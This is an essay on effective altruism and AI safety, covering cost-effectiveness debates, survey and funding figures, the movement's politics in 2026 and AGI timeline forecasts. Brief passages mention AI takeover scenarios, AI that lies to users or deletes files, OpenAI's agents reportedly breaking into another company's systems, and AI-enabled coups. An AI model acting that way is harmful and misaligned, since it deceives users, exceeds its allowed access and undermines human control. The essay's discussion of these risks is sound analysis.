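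Spending on AI safety is easier to justify for governments than for donors. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without longtermism, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year, 40 years are worth $2 million, or 400 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. AI safety could easily deserve more public money and still be a worse use of a donor's money than bednets. Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify extreme costs to the present generation.

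### Thorstad's objection: a dangerous future is a short one

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists their moral assumptions but disputes the second premise, that the future is vast. *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, this equals four centuries of value, and removing this century's risk would raise it to five. At a risk of 0.1%, doing so would raise it from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases because people who survive this century still face the same risk in the next.

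The result is a problem for the argument that AI safety matters enormously because the risk is so high. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to have an enormous future. Thorstad tries assuming that later centuries are more valuable, but this helps less than one might expect. Even if value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth only 4.5 present centuries, compared with 49,950 for removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk.

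Humanity could face high risk today and still have a vast future if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the "time of perils". If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same work is worth less than half a century. Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting the dangerous period to be short are weak. Space settlement, for example, would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could presumably also defeat a small colony on Mars. Thorstad does not examine one other reason, that advanced AI might bring the other risks under control.

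*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes particular calculations, including Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could last a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Every later generation would have to be careful too, which nobody alive today can ensure.

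Thorstad also argues that calculations about one danger often leave out the others. One estimate put the cost of preventing biological catastrophes at $18–50 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000. If the spending also reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. The best global health work costs about $100 per year of life saved.

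The last correction is to the number of future people. Longtermists tend to base this number on how many people a planet or galaxy could support, whereas demographers base it on how many children people will have. One projection, which assumes that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, puts the number of people yet to be born at only 20 to 30 billion. With that many future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI give a cost of roughly $3,300 to $5,000 per life. This is about the same as for bednets, down from an advantage of at least 4,000 to one.

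Toby Ord responded in the EA Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk eventually falls to a very low level. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so such levels occur in nature. Ord agreed that if risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large" and starts to approach the value for people alive now.

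Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that it survives long enough to get there. These odds reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which barely matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people. A commenter objected that the argument now depends on a powerful technology that removes nearly all other risks, and that people who do not believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept this.

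I think the reply works as arithmetic, since to reject it Thorstad would have to be extremely confident that humanity will never become safe. The drawback is that nearly all of the value now lies in futures that probably won't happen.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

The sixth premise, that people should always follow expected value, is harder to accept when the argument relies on improbable futures. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a theory that always favours such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

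Their main defence is that the alternatives also look bad. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, starting with a certain, fairly modest benefit. Each later gamble offers a far bigger prize with a very slightly lower chance of success. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble, but stopping at any point means refusing a vastly bigger prize because of a tiny drop in the chance of winning it, which also seems unreasonable.

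The probability of success also depends on whether we consider a whole programme or a single gift. A $1 billion programme with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is not a bizarre gamble, given that cyclists wear helmets against a risk of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride. A single donor who gives $10,000 has a far smaller chance of making the difference, perhaps one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear at that scale. But the present-people argument has large but limited stakes, and doesn't rely on a one in a trillion chance of a galactic civilisation. A donor can also think of the gift as a share of a bigger programme, much as a voter thinks of a vote.

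### Does the work reduce the risk?

The fourth premise, that money and work can lower the risk, has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their figure of 1% per $1 billion is a judgement. Researchers cannot run trials to test whether this work prevents extinction, as they can to test whether bednets prevent deaths.

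The work might even do harm, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.002 points, and the $41 billion in the earlier calculation shrinks to $820 million. Greaves and MacAskill themselves draw a comparison with longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence.

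Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. In the longtermist form of the argument, a sceptic would need quite extreme numbers for bednets to save more lives per dollar than AI work. If 10¹⁴ future people are expected, the AI risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, AI work would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination unreasonable but accept that others disagree. They add that a donor who doubts every existing project can fund research into which projects work, or save the money until a good one appears.

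This is a decent answer for someone who thinks the future is vast, because that leaves a lot of room for error even if the effort is badly aimed. It is weaker when the argument counts only people alive today, because a mistake by a factor of 100 can then reverse the result. That version of the argument has to rest on specific projects and reasons to think each one helps.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

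The fifth premise, neglectedness, is also the most likely to go out of date. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on the problem. They call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument, and say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise say the standard case is about the value of extra work on a small set of risks at present.

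AI companies now pay for safety research themselves, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers don't want a system that lies to them or deletes their files. As the companies spend more, an extra dollar from a donor is likely to add less.

The best reply is that a company's spending covers only some of the work. A company has good reasons to make its products obey their users, but much weaker reasons to pay for outsiders who check its claims, for rules that would slow it down, or for ways to stop its own leaders from gaining too much power. Its spending on more capable systems may also make the problem grow faster than its safety team can solve it. However, this reply supports a narrower conclusion than the original premise, which is that some AI safety work is probably still neglected. It gives a donor little reason to fund research that a company would have done anyway.

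### Moral and empirical disagreements, and the effect of short timelines

Whether possible people count and whether a benefit matters less because it comes later are both moral questions. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount on future welfare, simply for being in the future, would defeat their argument. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, raises another moral objection, based on views that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views also make it hard to explain why anyone should vote or cut their carbon emissions. The objection may not favour bednets much either, since each net has only a small chance of saving the child who sleeps under it.

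How large the future will be, how dangerous AI is, how much safety work helps and how neglected it is are all empirical questions. Two people with identical values could disagree about any of them and so fund different causes. The dispute over tiny probabilities is about how a rational person should choose under uncertainty, which is neither an empirical question nor a question of values.

Short timelines make several of the moral disputes less important. If an AI catastrophe came in ten years, roughly nine in ten of the people alive today would still be alive when it happened. If it came in ninety years, few of them would be, and the case for preventing it would rest mostly on people not yet born. Discounting also matters less. At 2% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about 82% of its value, while one a thousand years away keeps a few billionths. Thorstad's objections lose most of their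 force too. He acknowledges in *High risk, low reward* that they do little to challenge work that can be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

A person who expects AGI soon can put AI first without being a longtermist, provided they also think the danger is substantial and the work helps. But the sooner AGI arrives, the harder it is for the work to help. Research that needs twenty years may arrive too late, and donors have little time to save their money for a better project.

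## How much of effective altruism is about AI today?

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety gets more emphasis than any other cause in effective altruism right now, but that it would be false to say that effective altruism *is* AI safety. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he said global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Funding is only one measure of the movement, though, and members' priorities and the work of its organisations have changed at different rates from funding.

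### What members think

AI risks and global health tied for the highest rating in the 2024 EA Survey (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes, rating each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
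| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents rated the causes separately, so one person could name several top priorities. They also said how they would divide the movement's resources, giving on average 36.6% to near-term work for people, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term work for animals and 10.0% to everything else. These averages add up to about 106%, so they are only approximate shares. The longtermist category covered all global catastrophic risks, including pandemics and nuclear war, so AI would get only part of the 35%.

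Global health clearly ranked first in 2015. Ratings for most causes then rose until 2020 and have since diverged, with climate change and mental health falling to their lowest levels. Ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since these causes first appeared in the questionnaire, and they were the only ratings to rise between 2022 and 2024.

Engagement with the movement predicts respondents' answers better than anything else Rethink Priorities tested, including age, gender, ethnicity, being a student and year of joining. Respondents who described their engagement as high or considerable would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term work to help people. The rest would give 29.7% and 45.8%. This may be because people come to care about AI as they spend time with other effective altruists, or because those who already care about it find more reason to stay.

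The averages imply that about 57% of those who answered the question were in the highly engaged group. People who give to a bednet charity once a year and never read the EA Forum are unlikely to fill in the survey. If only a quarter of the wider movement were highly engaged, the same answers would average about 32% for longtermist causes and 42% for near-term work to help people.

People who rate AI risks highly tend to agree with longtermism, to accept a high chance of achieving nothing for a small chance of achieving a lot, and to expect much of the future's value to lie in digital minds. They also tend to be less willing to defer to mainstream experts. These views are more strongly associated with concern about AI than with concern about other existential risks.

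But longtermism can't easily explain why AI's rating has risen. The average respondent is neutral about longtermism, members are split into two camps, and agreement with it fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating went up. One reader of the results suggested that many people now worry about AI because they expect it within ten years. The researchers replied that respondents who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone who fears being killed by AI in 2032 might well choose that category, which mentions global catastrophic risks.

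These answers are all from 2024, before 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AI and before the political attacks of 2026. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. The 2024 ratings are therefore a poor guide to how members have reacted to the last two years, and AI's lead may well have grown since.

### Where the money goes

Funding has risen much faster than the ratings. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

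| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety: technical work, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million partway through the year |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | – | over $400 million | includes a $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |

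Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI safety made up at most 35% of it. The "over $400 million" in the bottom row comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and covers much besides medicine. Grantees in that portfolio persuaded France's largest chicken producer to improve its welfare standards and helped to legalise nine-storey apartment buildings near Californian railway stations. Coefficient Giving does not split the sum between people and animals. Excluding animal welfare and housing, it may well have spent less on global health in 2025 than on AI safety.

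Global health funding also rose very sharply in 2026. Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million for that year to the programmes that GiveWell recommends, then raised the figure to $1 billion in what it called a "one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports grants of $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and forecasts that the 2026 total will approach or pass $1 billion. Adding GiveWell's grants to Coefficient Giving's would count some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving supplies much of the money for the grants GiveWell recommends.

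Robinson is right about the past. GiveWell granted more in 2025 than Open Philanthropy had spent on extreme risks from AI in all the years up to 2023. But his claim no longer describes the largest funder, which now gives roughly $1 billion each to AI safety and GiveWell's programmes. If the surge in global health funding is a one-off and the AI budget keeps growing, AI will be well ahead in 2027.

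Coefficient Giving says its largest grant ever is $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, made jointly with GiveWell for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant is smaller, at $160 million, and is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for increasing its AI budget so quickly. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants now expects transformative AI sooner than before, and the funder expects a wave of new donations that organisations need time to prepare for. The second reason also applies to global health and farm animals, whose budgets are growing too. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, came from the global health side and was "a bit skeptical" of the interest in AI when he arrived, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy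 boom*.

Estimates for the whole movement depend on who is included. The magazine Compact counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Coefficient Giving is presumably one of the six. If so, it supplied most of that sum, and the movement's division of money between causes largely reflects one organisation's decisions. A wider estimate, from MacAskill's interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin, is about $1.8 billion in effective giving, after growth of 40–50% in a year. Neither figure is broken down by cause.

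### What the organisations work on

No one has published a count of how many effective altruist organisations work on AI, and any count would depend on which organisations still call themselves effective altruist. 80,000 Hours has moved most of its effort to AI. GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which passed 10,000 pledgers in 2025, have not. At Coefficient Giving, eight funds cover subjects such as lead poisoning, air pollution, foreign aid and farm animals.

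AI safety now has its own institutions, including fellowships and courses that accept people who have never read anything about effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) describes AI safety as becoming a separate movement in practice. Olvera, a former diplomat who attended an effective altruism conference in 2017, adds that many people who work on subjects like chip exports or cybersecurity would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

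The separation of AI safety from effective altruism makes AI's share of the movement hard to interpret. If AI researchers stop calling themselves effective altruists, they disappear from the EA Survey, and AI could fall in the survey's ratings in the same years that AI safety work doubled. MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that AI safety groups often displace EA groups on university campuses, which gave some people the impression that AI safety was replacing effective altruism.

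### MacAskill's three futures

MacAskill's remark about campuses comes from an essay on what effective altruism should become now that AI safety no longer depends on it. Some people he had met, especially around the Constellation office, see effective altruism as a legacy movement that can fade away without much loss, since it noticed AI about ten years before everyone else and has done its job. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

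MacAskill rejects both and proposes that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. This would include problems that remain even if alignment succeeds, such as:

- whether AI systems have welfare or should have rights, and what character companies should give them;
- how to stop someone using AI to stage a coup;
- how people can reason well when machines are very good at persuasion;
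- who should govern resources in space.

In his rough numbers, perhaps 30% or more of the movement's teaching and half of its online debate would cover causes beyond the established ones. About 15% of its people would work mainly on these causes at first, and later 30% or more. Work on global health and animal welfare would continue.

His main argument is that these areas are as important as technical alignment and much more neglected. He writes that a technical researcher at some AI companies could start on around $1 million a year including shares, whereas hardly anyone is training people to work on AI-enabled coups. He also thinks the work suits people who take ethics seriously and don't mind strange questions. His second argument is that effective altruism has lost its intellectual direction. He finds its online forum dull and says many of its best thinkers have stopped posting there,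 but thinks new questions might bring them back.

He also borrows a formula from economics to argue for improving the movement's culture ahead of its size. In the simplest version:

V = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here V is the good that the movement does, K its money, L its labour, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with labour. Because A multiplies everything else, improving it does more good as the movement grows. If money and labour both double, a 10% improvement in A produces twice as much extra good as before. MacAskill suspects that money can't replace people as easily as this version implies, and that returns diminish with size. He presents the model as a sketch for economists to correct.

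For student groups, he added an argument about timing. A typical member in 2025 was about 20 and needed perhaps three years before contributing anything useful to AI safety. If AGI came quickly, 2028 would be too late to affect alignment, but questions about rights and power would still be open. One objection was that AI safety groups were booming and an effective altruism group might miss out on that growth. He thought the objection was strong, and settled for having both kinds of group where possible.

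Several critics doubted that the movement was adrift. One pointed out that effective altruists can do an enormous amount of good by carrying out their old ideas, without new ones. MacAskill replied that this would be true if the movement had already found the right causes and the world were not about to change, but he did not think either condition held.

Another commenter worried that newcomers to the new fields could easily achieve nothing or push a whole field in a bad direction, because the fields are so young, offer so little feedback and have even fewer mentors than AI safety. MacAskill had partly anticipated this concern by suggesting that most people pursue other careers for now and switch later. A researcher on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, feared that an influx of utilitarians would frame every problem in terms of individuals and their welfare,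 and so overlook how institutions and cultures change.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the most fundamental criticism. He suspects that some of these problems can't be solved without pausing AI for decades. He gave consciousness as an example, since nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has it. A movement whose members build careers on having solutions might become overconfident and make it harder to agree on a pause. MacAskill, who favours slowing down at around human-level AI, replied that extra time has diminishing returns. If so, stretching a six-month burst of progress to a year could help as much as stretching one decade to two, and would be far easier.

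Dai replied that returns may not diminish when several problems must all be solved. In his example, the chance of solving any one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after a ten-year pause and 87.5% after twenty years, so for a single problem the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if there are four independent problems, and failing at one ruins the outcome, the chance of solving them all rises from about 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This depends on all four being essential. If solving three still gives a decent future, MacAskill's view of a modest slowdown looks better.

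### Does building effective altruism help AI go well?

At about the same time, Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, defended effective altruism on narrower grounds. Writing in a personal capacity, she argued that even an organisation that cares only about AI should teach effective altruist ideas and encourage people to join the community.

Koehler's reasoning begins with how little anyone knows about what will help make AI go well. The field is like a start-up that is still testing its products and has nothing ready to scale up. People working in it must be able to change course, and they will face moral questions that common sense doesn't cover, such as what humans owe to an AI system that can suffer. They will also be surrounded by money, status and political power, and a community that openly rewards doing the right thing can help them resist the temptation. Koehler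 considered the alternatives and judged that the rationalists care more about accurate beliefs than about doing good, that the professional AI safety community mostly avoids explicit moral reasoning, and that starting a new movement would take too long.

Some readers thought effective altruists already had a poor record of resisting those pressures. One described the movement's AI safety work as a talent programme for the AI company Anthropic and said young members were afraid to disagree with the respectable view. Another commenter, citing experience of the least glamorous AI safety projects, replied that effective altruists made up more than 80% of the people on them, but under a quarter of the AI companies' trust and safety teams.

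People also disagreed about whether effective altruists do the best work. A defender listed more than a dozen prominent researchers who share the movement's values, including some who reject the label. A critic replied that the people shaping AGI are the ones building it, and they mostly don't have those values. Another pointed out that the defence was circular, because if effective altruists decide which kinds of work are most valuable, and then train and fund people to do them, they will find many effective altruists at the top.

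Koehler's case is strongest on flexibility, because the movement took up AI long before the subject was respectable. It is much less clear that people need to join a community to think this way, or that teaching helps. One reader of her memo suspected that introductory material mostly serves to find people who already think like effective altruists and connect them with each other.

Claire Zabel, who works on AI at Coefficient Giving, advised fellow recruiters in 2022 to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism. MacAskill thought this shift had since gone too far. Zabel replied that most of the movement's leading thinkers still hold its values and pursue AI safety for that reason, but no longer think promoting effective altruism is the best way to do so. In her view, much of what looks like people abandoning the movement is people working on AI safety.

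### The attacks of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, several leading figures in AI called for slower development because of catastrophic risks. President Trump responded that fear of AI was a hoax, and his officials attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collects that week's attacks. They include the Department of War's slogan and a remark by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants regulation and would handicap the United States against China.

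The attacks on effective altruism by the Trump administration and its allies were an organised effort. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were targeting Dario Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking its interest in animal welfare, which is unrelated to AI.

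The movement's demographics make it easy to criticize. Nolan and Forlini cite survey figures in which 70% of effective altruists lean left, about 69% are men and 75% are white, with an average age of 32. Criticism comes from the left as well as the right. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

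It is uncertain how much damage these attacks have done. After the campaign began, a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Nolan and Forlini think that hostility to AI seems to have grown. This doesn't show that the attacks backfired, because people had many other reasons to worry. OpenAI's agents, for example, had broken into another company's systems that July. The poll also measured fear of AI, and voters who share that fear could still distrust anyone they associate with effective altruism. That distrust would be the main harm to people trying to get safety laws passed.

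Robinson was optimistic in November, saying that people were now curious about the movement and citing attendance at its October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. But the people at the conference already like effective altruism, so their attendance is weak evidence of what a senator's staff think of it.

### Should AI safety people disown the label?

Many people had already stopped using the name "effective altruism" after the FTX collapse, and the attacks on it gave others a reason to do the same. An AI bill may have wide support, but a link with effective altruism lets opponents talk about shrimp welfare instead of the bill, so its drafters have a clear reason to avoid the name. Many researchers were never effective altruists, so it is also accurate for them to reject the label.

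Olvera, by contrast, wants the rest of the movement to speak up and explain that effective altruism also paid for bednets, malaria vaccine trials and the removal of lead from paint. She thinks a loud minority, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%, has come to represent everyone. She suspects that more of them privately believe the risk is smaller and express certainty to spur action, which many people in AI safety consider dishonest. This is her impression from conversations, and it would be hard to prove.

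Other critics think campaigners should distance themselves from effective altruism whatever its public image. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry to restrain it and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

MacAskill argued against hiding the connection almost a year before the attacks. He wrote that since FTX, leading effective altruists had fallen into a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand before asking what was true. He thought this had not improved the brand and had mainly caused online discussion to decline. He wanted experienced people to mention effective altruism openly in a podcast or two each year, arguing that a movement with unpopular ideas will be controversial whatever it does.

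Amodei's experience suggests that rejecting the effective altruist label offers limited protection from critics. According to Scribner, he has never identified as an effective altruist, yet Trump's allies made him their main target. Critics also decide for themselves who counts as one. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), who has many friends among the rationalists, labels their whole community "the EA formation", whatever its members call themselves.

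Disowning effective altruism is also harder for some people than for others. A computer scientist who came to AI safety from a university department can truthfully say that the movement had nothing to do with it. Someone who found the field through an effective altruism group and whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving may honestly no longer identify with the movement, but would look evasive if they denied any connection and a reporter then found the grant.

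## When do leaders in AI safety expect AGI?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees when they expected AGI, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, doing each one better and more cheaply than a human. The definition includes physical jobs, and a job counts once someone could build a machine to do it, even if no employer uses one.

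| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance (59 answers) | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

Of the 59 respondents, 22% gave at least a 50% chance of AGI arriving by 2030, and 73% gave at least a 50% chance of it arriving by 2035. Several said that the question's inclusion of physical jobs had pushed their dates back, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

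The middle half of the answers to the first question spans five years, but one person's forecast can cover a much wider range. In January 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

A Summit also took place in 2023. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes the plans for it, with about 160 attendees, but gives no forecasts to compare with those from 2026. A few people who kept publishing their forecasts provide a better record of how expectations changed.

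### From computing costs to dates

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted the most influential early forecast to LessWrong. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the report might well contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. It was over 200 pages long, and for several years people in AI safety largely used its framework to argue about timelines.

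Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she used biology as a guide, which is why people call the report "biological anchors".

1. **Estimate what a brain does.** Cotra's central guess was about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second.
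2. **Estimate what it would take to train a machine to match it.** A person reaches adulthood in roughly a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. That is the low anchor. The high one, about 10⁴¹, is a guess at all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The other anchors mostly lie in between. Three of them assume a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity, and differ in how long the network must work on a task before it finds out whether it did well. Another takes the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the network.
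3. **Weight the anchors.** Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors and only 5% on the low one. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she held back 10% in case every anchor was far too low.
4. **Forecast what a developer could afford.** Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would cut the amount required at a similar rate, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of a large economy's output.
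5. **Combine them.** For each year, the model gives the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount, averaged over the anchors.

The result was a probability of about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra gave 2050 as her own median.

Estimates that differ by 17 powers of ten can still yield a date because the trends in step 4 multiply together. In the early years, they increase the effective computation a developer can buy about tenfold every two and a half years, so an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date by less than eight years. But the date then depends on those trends continuing, and on the assumption that enough computation plus ordinary research produces the right kind of AI at all.

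Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, recommended the method with some reservations. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the best available way to make a best guess, but acknowledged that it had nothing like the decades of expert work behind climate models. He thought it was better for setting bounds on the date than for picking a specific one.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. This was partly because she now pictured a more modest system. AI that could automate AI research could bring about the rest without first matching people at everything. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which favours the anchors that require less computation. On 14 January 2026, by then working at the evaluation organisation METR, she published forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's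 *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that a month later her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Cotra's 2020 method forecasts capability from the inputs to an AI system, while METR measures what the system can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

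METR timed people on a range of mostly software tasks and had the models attempt the same ones. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a couple of minutes and usually fail at those that take a day or more. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50%. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task within minutes.

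In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Using a new and harder set of tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. At the old rate it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

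| Horizon | Reached if it doubles every 3.6 months | Reached if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (about 167 hours) | autumn 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year (about 2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

These dates are only extrapolations from the November 2026 figure, not METR's forecasts, and nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. A model that fails half the time is also too unreliable to do a job well, though horizons at 80% reliability have grown at much the same rate, according to METR's FAQ, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

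The measurements also get less reliable as tasks get longer. When METR revised its method in January 2026, it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the top of the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, at 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size moves a forecast date by only about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months. The bigger problem is what the tasks leave out. METR found that models do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to admirers sharing the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, when it tracks software tasks.

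### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which is best known for "AI 2027". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a sequel to a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which held up well enough to impress readers and was followed by a job offer from OpenAI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", ranks first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND.

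"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a detailed story about an AI company whose systems take over its programming early in 2027. The company uses these systems to speed up its research and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible, but every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's pace matched his co-author Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

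AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the two men's median forecasts over several years. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work. Some of the older entries were converted from answers to slightly different questions. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

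| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (before December) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

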